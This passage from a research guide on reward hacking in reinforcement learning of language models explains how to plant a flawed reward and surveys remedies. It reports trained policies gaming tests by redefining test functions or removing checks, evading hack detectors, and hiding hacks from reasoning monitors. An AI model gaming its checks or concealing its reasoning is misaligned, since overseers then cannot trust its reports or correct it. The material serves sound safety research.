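2. **Plant the cue.** Add a wrong hint to half of the training problems, for example "A friend got 42", using a number that a plausible slip would produce. Prepare the test questions in two versions, with and without a wrong hint.

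3. **Write the reward.** Give 1 point for a correct answer, 2 points for an answer that matches the wrong hint (so that following it always pays better), and 0 for anything else.

4. **Audit the reward.** Score a few hundred answers before training, including some with no box and some with two boxes, and read the highest-scoring ones. If a learned reward model is to replace the code, train it on pairs in which the hinted answer beats the correct one, plus pairs without hints in which the correct answer wins. Then test it on about 400 new pairs of each kind. It should prefer the hinted answer in nearly all of the first kind and the correct one in most of the second.

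5. **Measure the base rate.** Draw 16 answers to each of 250 problems with hints, the number that Lyu and colleagues used for each set of problems. Count how many answers match the hint, and on how many different problems.

6. **Try best-of-n.** From each set of 16 answers, pick the one with the highest reward, then repeat the selection without the bonus. At a base rate of 3% on every problem, about 39% of the sets contain an answer that matches the hint, so the flawed reward should pick a wrong answer at least that often. If the two selections are equally accurate, the policy hardly ever follows the hint or the reward code has a bug.

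7. **Raise the base rate if necessary.** With the settings below, a step has 128 answers to problems with hints. Reaching an exposure of 1.92 therefore takes a base rate of 1.5%. If the rate is lower, fine-tune the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing 1–4% of them with answers that follow a wrong hint. Lyu and colleagues used two passes and a learning rate of 0.00001 for this stage.

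8. **Train with GRPO**, using the same starting model for the flawed reward and for the control without the bonus.

An experiment that fine-tunes the policy on exploits can still show that the flawed reward makes a rare behavior common and lowers accuracy, but it can't show that the policy would have found the exploit by itself.

| Setting | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per step | 32 problems, 8 answers each | Lyu and colleagues |
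| Learning rate | 0.000001, constant | Lyu and colleagues |
| Clipping limits | 20% down, 28% up | Lyu and colleagues |
| KL penalty | none | Lyu and colleagues |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 | Lyu and colleagues |
| Longest answer | 1,536 tokens | Lyu and colleagues |
| Evaluation | every 10 steps | Lyu and colleagues |
| Length of run | 300 steps, then up to 600 if the exploit hasn't taken over | first figure from Lyu and colleagues, second a suggestion |
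| Points for following the hint | 2 | suggestion |
| Test set | 500 questions, each with and without a hint | suggestion |
| Random seeds | at least 3 for each reward | suggestion |

Lyu and colleagues' runs took about 2 to 7 hours each on a single 96-gigabyte graphics card. Their policy had 1.5 billion parameters, so one with 4 billion will probably take longer. If the exploit is present but spreads too slowly, a higher learning rate is worth trying. Wu and Tang used a learning rate of 0.00007 with 16 prompts, 16 answers to each, and a KL coefficient of 0.001.

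As in the three-answer example, the rewards should allow accuracy to rise before it falls. Suppose a group contains five correct answers, two ordinary wrong ones and one that follows the hint. The mean reward is 0.88, and the advantages are +0.21 for correct answers, −1.46 for ordinary wrong ones and +1.88 for the one that follows the hint. Training therefore favours both correct answers and following the hint. Later, a group might contain three correct answers, one ordinary wrong one and four that follow the hint. The mean reward is 1.38 and a correct answer has an advantage of −0.54, so training makes correct answers rarer.

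The log should record the points for correctness and for following the hint separately, because a rise in the total could come from either. It should also include accuracy with and without hints, the share of answers that follow the hint, and the share of groups that contain at least one such answer. Lyu and colleagues date the start of hacking to the first of two consecutive evaluations in which the exploit rate is at least 5 percentage points above its starting level.

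Training can reasonably stop when at least 90% of answers to questions with hints have followed the hint at three evaluations in a row, or at step 600 if hacking hasn't started by then. An early fall in the exploit rate is not a reason to stop, since the rate also fell for Wu and Tang's policies before rising again.

The experiment succeeds if, with every seed, the reward keeps rising while accuracy on questions with hints falls at least 10 points below its peak. Most of the newly wrong answers should match the hint, and the control without the bonus shouldn't show a similar fall. If the policy follows every hint, accuracy on these questions will be zero and their average reward will be 2, which makes this outcome easy to recognise. Accuracy on questions without hints should stay near its peak. If it falls too, either the harm extends beyond the rewarded exploit or the training has become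 unstable.

### When the run doesn't work

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on GRPO runs with one or a few GPUs, recommends starting from the symptom and making one quick check before changing the algorithm. If the reward is zero, for example, Verma first checks the variation within groups, the code that extracts answers, and the reward for correct formatting. Verma also describes an evaluation in which the ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500, so a larger test set may be enough to resolve an odd result.

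Training can also break down in ways largely unrelated to the planted flaw. Baronio and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model eventually produced repetitive nonsense. Its reasoning normally began with "Okay," but about 15 steps before the nonsense appeared, it started using odd variants such as "Okay Amigos". A KL penalty slowed learning without making the model more stable. Limiting the size of each update more tightly and changing how the loss accounts for answer length delayed the nonsense until step 100.

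| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Reward flat at zero | The checker finds no valid answers, or the policy can't do the task | Check the answer extraction and formatting first (Verma), then use easier problems (suggestion) |
| Reward flat above zero, exploit absent | Base rate too low | Sample several thousand answers, then fine-tune on a few exploits (Lyu and colleagues, *Countdown-Code*) |
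| Reward and accuracy both rising, exploit rare | The policy can still gain more from correct work | Train for longer or raise the bonus (suggestion), or use harder problems (Lyu and colleagues, Wu and Tang) |
| Reward and exploit rising, accuracy steady | Answers can contain the cue and still be correct | Reward a cue that conflicts with the right answer (suggestion) |
| Reward rising, accuracy steady, exploit absent | The policy is exploiting something else, or the true measure misses a real improvement | Look at each part of the reward separately (Verma) and read the highest-scoring answers (suggestion) |
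| Exploit common at first, then rarer | Early attempts at the exploit fail | Keep training, and count attempts and successes separately (Wu and Tang) |
| Reward and accuracy both collapse | Unstable training | Limit the size of updates (Baronio and colleagues) or lower the learning rate (suggestion) |
| Accuracy also falls in the control | A cause other than the bonus | Check for answers that reach the length limit and for extraction errors (suggestion) |

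## Testing remedies on a known flaw

Once a planted flaw reliably lowers accuracy, the same set-up can test remedies. The experimenter keeps the same flaw, starting model, prompts and seeds, adds one remedy, and measures accuracy again. Suppose accuracy on questions with wrong hints ends at 85% in the control without the bonus and at 20% under the flawed reward. A remedy that raises accuracy to 72% has recovered 52 of the 65 points lost, or 80%.

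The proxy reward can't show whether the remedy worked. Many remedies change the reward, so scores with and without them aren't comparable. A remedy can also reduce hacking by preventing the policy from learning anything, so accuracy on questions without hints should be measured too. Some remedies may only delay hacking. A KL penalty, which acted much like early stopping in OpenAI's experiments, could appear to prevent hacking in a short test, so a run with a remedy should continue well past the point where the exploit took over without it.

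### Paying for good behaviour only when the answer is right

Verma describes a flawed reward and its replacement in a 4-billion-parameter agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. This is one practitioner's account of runs on a small budget. The original reward was a weighted sum of five terms. The main term was F1, which scores the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one from 0 to 1. The agent also earned points for using words from the passages it had found, and lost points for searching too often, repeating queries and making malformed tool calls.

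At about step 500, 26.8% of answers matched the correct one exactly. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302, when answers grew so long that they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

Verma blames the sum, because the agent could earn points for good search behaviour whether or not its answer was right. Changing the weights would have changed which behaviour paid best without closing the gap. Verma instead multiplied the other four terms by a correctness gate:

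reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (other terms)

Here σ is the same function as in the reward-model loss. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer.

Suppose a careful strategy gets 40% of answers exactly right and the rest completely wrong, and earns 0.1 from the other terms. A showy strategy always has an F1 of 0.1 but earns 0.5 from the other terms. The showy strategy wins 0.60 to 0.50 under the sum, but the careful one wins 0.43 to 0.13 with the gate.

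Verma reports that a run without the gate did not collapse, but it performed worse and declined. How much the gate helped is unclear because accuracy figures for these agents are unreliable. Two evaluations of the best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma hasn't resolved this 7.7-point difference, which is larger than the 6.9-point fall that led to the gate.

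Three of the four terms the gate controls are penalties, so an agent with a completely wrong answer isn't penalized for twenty pointless searches. Verma warns that the gate can't help when the policy is almost always wrong, because the gate then stays shut. The benefit of a smooth gate over an on-off switch is that a nearly right answer earns some credit. Verma prefers the smooth gate partly because it is differentiable, but this doesn't matter in GRPO, which never differentiates the reward.

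The gate requires the correct answer to every training question, and a designer who has those answers could reward correctness alone. When Verma tried that, the agent made far too many tool calls and training collapsed, so the other reward terms seem to have been useful.

A bonus for polite phrases under a tight length limit would test this remedy better than a bonus for following wrong hints, because the policy could still earn the politeness bonus after answering correctly. The gate would remove the bonus for following wrong hints altogether, so that test would be too easy.

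### Combining several reward models

Designers without an answer key can compare the scores of several reward models. Coste and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Like OpenAI, they used a large gold model and small proxies. They also ran a version with 25% of the preference labels flipped, to imitate disagreement between human labellers.

They tried two cautious ways of combining the scores. One uses the lowest score, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. If four reward models score an answer 3 and the fifth scores it 0, the average is 2.4, the lowest score is 0, and the average minus the variance is 0.96. One low score can therefore greatly reduce the combined score of an answer that the other models overrate.

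With best-of-n, these methods almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved performance by up to 70%. They also reduced overoptimisation under PPO, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance. The results held with and without the flipped labels.

Random flips are a mild test, though. The better answer is still preferred 75% of the time, so a reward model with enough data can learn the right ranking. A planted flaw, by contrast, pushes every reward model trained on the same biased pairs in the same direction. If all five models give an answer a score of 3, the lowest score is also 3 and the variance is zero.

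Later results have been less encouraging. In a test by Liu and colleagues, an ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy, and Rentschler and Roberts's average of four judges didn't prevent collapse on GSM8K. Neither result rules out that ensembles could still help when their members make different errors. With a planted flaw, the experimenter can easily check this by biasing the training data of one reward model, then two, and so on up to all five.

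### Correcting one bias at a time

A designer who knows what the reward model overrates can subtract a penalty for it from the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and an open 8-billion-parameter reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

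The penalty made answers shorter, as intended. The policy also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, didn't change. Without the penalty, both confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused both changes.

Lamparth and colleagues think the pressure to raise the score shifted from length to confidence. A simpler mechanism may also have contributed, since expressing doubt takes words and a per-token penalty directly favours leaving it out. Shorter answers may also omit reasoning that helps with open-ended questions. Whatever the cause, anyone who checked only length would have judged the remedy a success.

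An extra cue in the three-answer example shows how pressure can shift. Suppose the policy starts with 60% right answers scoring 1, 38% plain wrong answers scoring 0, 1% wrong answers with cue A scoring 3, and 1% wrong answers with cue B scoring 2.5. The remedy removes the bonus for A, so those answers score 0. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives these results:

| | Accuracy | Wrong with cue A | Wrong with cue B |
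|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 1% | 1% |
| λ = 0.5, no remedy | 43% | 39% | 14% |
| λ = 0.5, A corrected | 70% | 0.2% | 24% |
| λ = 0.25, no remedy | 2% | 87% | 12% |
| λ = 0.25, A corrected | 13% | almost 0% | 87% |

At λ = 0.5, accuracy is above its starting level, so the remedy seems to work, but B has become more common. With a weaker KL penalty, B replaces A almost completely. On the reference model's answers, the correction raises the reward model's accuracy on right–wrong pairs from 95% to 97.5%, so the corrected reward model would score better on a standard test in every row.

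Lamparth and colleagues proved a more general version of this. No score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that works from one that shifts the bias or makes the policy worse, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set. This is because the optimised policy may give quite different answers. They also surveyed 30 published methods for correcting preference-learning biases, and none had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias rather than shifted it.

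They recommend optimising at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward, by best-of-n or RL, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. Best-of-n is a useful first check because it takes little compute. Measuring a fixed list of features will miss cases where the policy starts exploiting a feature that isn't on the list, so accuracy is still the test of whether the remedy helped.

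### Training for the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues avoid naming the flaw at all. They assume only that the proxy has a certain correlation, ρ, with the true reward on the reference policy's answers. Many possible rewards fit that assumption, and the policy trains to do as well as it can under the worst of them. If the proxy gain is in standard deviations, this means maximising

ρ × proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

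where χ² is the measure of drift that Laidlaw and colleagues used. The second term penalises whatever part of the drift the rise in proxy reward doesn't account for. A low correlation makes this penalty heavier.

The original three-answer example is small enough to solve by hand. Given its correlation of 0.84 and the average and spread of the true reward, only two rewards fit.

| Answer | Proxy | True reward | The other reward that fits |
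|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Plain wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Wrong with the cue | 3 | 0 | 4.79 |

A policy that is always right earns 1 under the true reward but 0.76 under the other reward. The best compromise is to give right answers 95% of the time and wrong answers with the cue 5% of the time, which earns 0.95 under both. With an ordinary KL penalty, accuracy in this example never exceeded about 73%.

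That success depends on the assumed correlation. Any value up to about 0.93 leads to the same policy. At 0.95, even the less favourable of the two rewards is higher for the cue than for a right answer, so the best policy under this objective always answers wrongly. Measuring the correlation requires true labels for a sample of the reference policy's answers. Liu and colleagues instead tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.4 for their language model. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the value.

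That experiment used a reward model with 70 million parameters as the proxy and one with 8 billion to supply the true reward. Their method had the best worst-case reward, which is unsurprising because that is what it optimises. On the true reward, which is the better test, it was competitive with the alternatives but had no clear advantage. It may also be too cautious for long answers, where χ² becomes very large after modest drift and the penalty can block useful changes along with harmful ones.

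### Penalising or discarding detected hacks

Other remedies leave the reward's flaw in place and try to catch answers that exploit it. In late 2025, researchers compared several such remedies on LeetCode programming problems. They gave Qwen3-4B a loophole, like the one in Wu and Tang's experiments, that let it define its own version of the function that tested its program. The model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers before training, and hacked in about 79% after 200 steps of GRPO.

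The researchers measured hacking on problems with the loophole and coding ability on problems without it. If they had measured only hacking, a remedy that stopped the policy from learning to program could have looked excellent. They compared each remedy with both the hacked policy and a policy trained without the loophole, using three random seeds for each.

One remedy subtracted a penalty from the reward of any answer a detector flagged. Another excluded flagged answers from training. With a perfect detector, the penalty kept hacking at about 0% and exclusion kept it at 0.9%. Exclusion was slightly worse because the policy still learned from correct programs that also redefined the test function, so attempts to hack kept growing.

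Both remedies also produced models that were better at programming than those trained without the loophole. This is hard to explain for the penalty, which only cancelled a hack's reward for passing the tests. The hack then received the same reward as a failed attempt at a real solution, which is nearly what it would have received without the loophole. The advantage may not be real, since there were only three seeds.

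A perfect detector requires the complete set of true tests, and a designer who has those could use them as the reward. The results with imperfect detectors are therefore more useful, and they suggest that accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a detector works. One imperfect detector was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It classified only 80% of answers correctly during training, but using it as a penalty kept the hacking rate at 0%. A detector made by flipping 10% of the correct labels was more accurate, but the model learned to hack in one of the three runs that used it as a penalty, and the hacking rate averaged 15% across the three.

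The third imperfect detector was Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic language model used as a judge. It was right only about half the time but caught roughly 85–95% of the hacks. The penalty still gave some protection, but the policy learned to hack in two of the three runs that discarded flagged answers. The judge's many false alarms also made the policy worse at programming.

The failed run with flipped labels shows how to size a penalty. Correct formatting earned 0.5 points and passing the tests earned another 3, with a penalty of 3 for flagged answers. If the detector misses 10% of hacks, a hack earns on average

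0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest failure earns 0.5, so on problems the policy almost never solves, hacking still earns more on average, even though the detector catches nine hacks in ten. Ignoring false alarms, a penalty above 3/0.9, or 3.33 points, would make hacking earn less than failing honestly. If the detector missed 30% of hacks, the penalty would have to exceed 4.29. A larger penalty also takes more reward from each honest answer the detector wrongly flags.

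Discarding fails differently. When the detector flags most of a batch, few answers are left to learn from, so any hacks it missed have a large influence. In one run with the probe, the share of discarded answers passed 50% and hacks came to dominate the updates.

The researchers also tested inoculation prompting, which asks for the exploit during training and removes the request afterwards. Because the prompt already makes the exploit likely, training should have less effect on the policy's behaviour without the prompt. Results ranged widely, from policies that hacked little after training to policies that had learned the exploit almost completely. The most protective prompt explained the loophole in detail, but it also reduced coding ability the most, and writing it required knowing the flaw.

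### When the policy avoids the detector

The LeetCode experiment flipped labels at random, so no kind of hack reliably escaped detection. Real detectors tend to miss particular kinds, and a penalty then makes those the most rewarding hacks left. In one LeetCode run with the judge, the model learned to hack and its answers grew much longer. The judge was less accurate on long answers.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, deliberately tested a detector with a blind spot. They trained Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic puzzles from *Countdown-Code*, starting from a version that already hacked in 4.7% of answers. The detector caught every answer that replaced the test with one that always passes, but missed all other hacks, such as removing the check that each number appears only once.

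With a penalty, the policy stopped replacing the test but removed that check in about 26% of answers. The size of the penalty made little difference. Anyone evaluating the policy with the same detector would have measured a hacking rate of zero.

Wu and Tang tried to build a detector that doesn't need examples of the hack. They took 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming, one involving a shortcut and one not, and used the average difference in the model's activations between them as a "shortcut direction". A randomly chosen hack scored higher along this direction than another answer 97% of the time, compared with 51–57% for directions representing verbosity, formality and code style.

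Wu and Tang then subtracted a penalty from the reward of answers with above-average shortcut scores. They gave no bonus for low scores, since a bonus would have rewarded the policy for pushing its shortcut score down. They report that the penalty suppressed hacking more robustly than blocking the shortcut direction while the model wrote its answers. The method may not work on every flaw. For example, using the word "AI" more often doesn't resemble taking a shortcut, so exploiting a planted keyword might not raise the shortcut score at all.

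Another way to detect hacks is to read the policy's written reasoning, where it may describe what it is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for it, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

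During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution features are a fair measure of hacking, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4/11.2). In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

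The 61% fall would have looked like progress to anyone who searched only the reasoning. This is another reason to detect a planted exploit from the answer itself, as the GSM8K recipe does. It is also safer to evaluate a remedy with a detector that wasn't used in training.

### Confining what the policy learns from hacks

Ward, Hu and colleagues use the detector to control where the policy learns rather than what it earns. Their method, GRAFT, works as follows.

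1. Add two sets of new neurons to the model and freeze the original weights. Call one set "retain" and the other "forget".
2. Keep both sets active while the policy writes answers to the flawed task.
3. Let unflagged answers update both sets. Let flagged answers update only the forget set, at double strength.
4. Alternate this with training on a task without the loophole, using only the retain set, so that it learns to work alone.
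5. Remove the forget set at the end.

The detector never changes an answer's reward, so the policy gains no reward by evading it. Ideally, the hacking ends up in the neurons that the designer removes.

On the arithmetic puzzles, the policy replaced the test in up to 38% of answers before removal. After removal, hacking of every kind fell nearly to zero. On a version of the puzzles where hacking was impossible, the policy solved about 16 percentage points more than the starting model. As a control, Ward and colleagues trained both sets of neurons on every answer and then removed one set. That policy solved puzzles equally well but still hacked in about 22% of answers, so adding and deleting neurons isn't enough without directing the updates.

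The detector caught only one kind of hack, yet the others didn't spread either. This may be because GRPO compares each answer with others in its group. If most of them already earn full reward by replacing the test, an answer that removes a different check earns no more than they do, so training hardly reinforces it. A penalty removes this effect by reducing the reward for the detected hack.

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, on six simpler tasks. In one, which closely resembles a planted keyword, the policy answered simple questions and earned 1 point for a correct answer. On questions about colour, it earned another 0.1 for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The detector flagged all of these words except "indeed". When flagged words were penalised, the policy learned to use "indeed" consistently. GRAFT led to less hacking than the other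 methods across the six tasks, though here the training that used only the retain set also penalised flagged words.

The largest test used Qwen3-32B without RL. Ward and colleagues trained it to imitate records of coding agents at work, half of which contained hacks, and labelled only a fifth of those hacks. When they told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did, which is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3%. The model without this training cheated on about 30% of the tasks, as did a model trained on data without hacks. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods had low hacking rates and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

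GRAFT can fail if the policy starts producing only hacks, because it then has no honest answers to learn from. It can also store useful skills in the forget set, and those skills are lost when the designer removes the set. Ward and colleagues often found that GRAFT led to lower performance on the intended task than a penalty did. They also chose tasks where they knew that penalties would lead to undetected hacking, so their results don't show how often penalties have this effect elsewhere. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments as limited to small models and simple monitors.

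### What each remedy needs

A remedy may work well in an experiment because the experimenter has information that a designer facing an unknown flaw lacks. The table lists what each remedy needs and how it can fail.

| Remedy | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness gate | True answers to the training questions | The policy is almost always wrong, so the gate stays shut |
| Ensemble | Several reward models with different errors | All of them share the flaw |
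| Correcting one bias | Knowledge of the flaw | The policy exploits another bias |
| Training for the worst plausible reward | An estimate of the proxy's correlation with the truth | The estimate is too high |
| Penalty for detected hacks | A detector that catches nearly all hacks | The policy learns hacks that the detector misses |
| Discarding detected hacks | A detector with few misses and few false alarms | Missed hacks dominate the remaining answers |
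| Inoculation prompting | A prompt that brings out the exploit | The policy still hacks without the prompt |
| GRAFT | A detector for some hacks, and ideally a similar task without the flaw | Undetected hacks don't end up in the removed neurons |

Using true answers in training is the most dependable of these remedies because it works even if no one knows what the flaw is. The answers may not have to cover every question, since answers to 1% of the problems nearly prevented the collapse on GSM8K. When only a few true answers are available, any more elaborate remedy is worth comparing with simply using those answers in training.

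Remedies that need a detector depend on someone recognising at least one kind of hack. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tests a method similar to GRAFT that doesn't use labelled hacks. The method starts one of the two sets of neurons from a direction in the model's activations that represents hacking, in the hope that this set will absorb most of what the policy learns from hacks. It suppressed about 63% of the hacking, while versions with labelled examples suppressed nearly all of it.

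A remedy designed using knowledge of one flaw may not work on an unknown one. An experimenter can test this by planting two flaws and using only one to design the remedy. In the GSM8K recipe, half the wrong hints could come from a friend and half from a textbook, with the same bonus for following either. The detector would flag only the friend's hints, and the experimenter would tune the penalty, prompt or other settings on those. Accuracy on problems with textbook hints would show how well the remedy works on a flaw it wasn't designed for.
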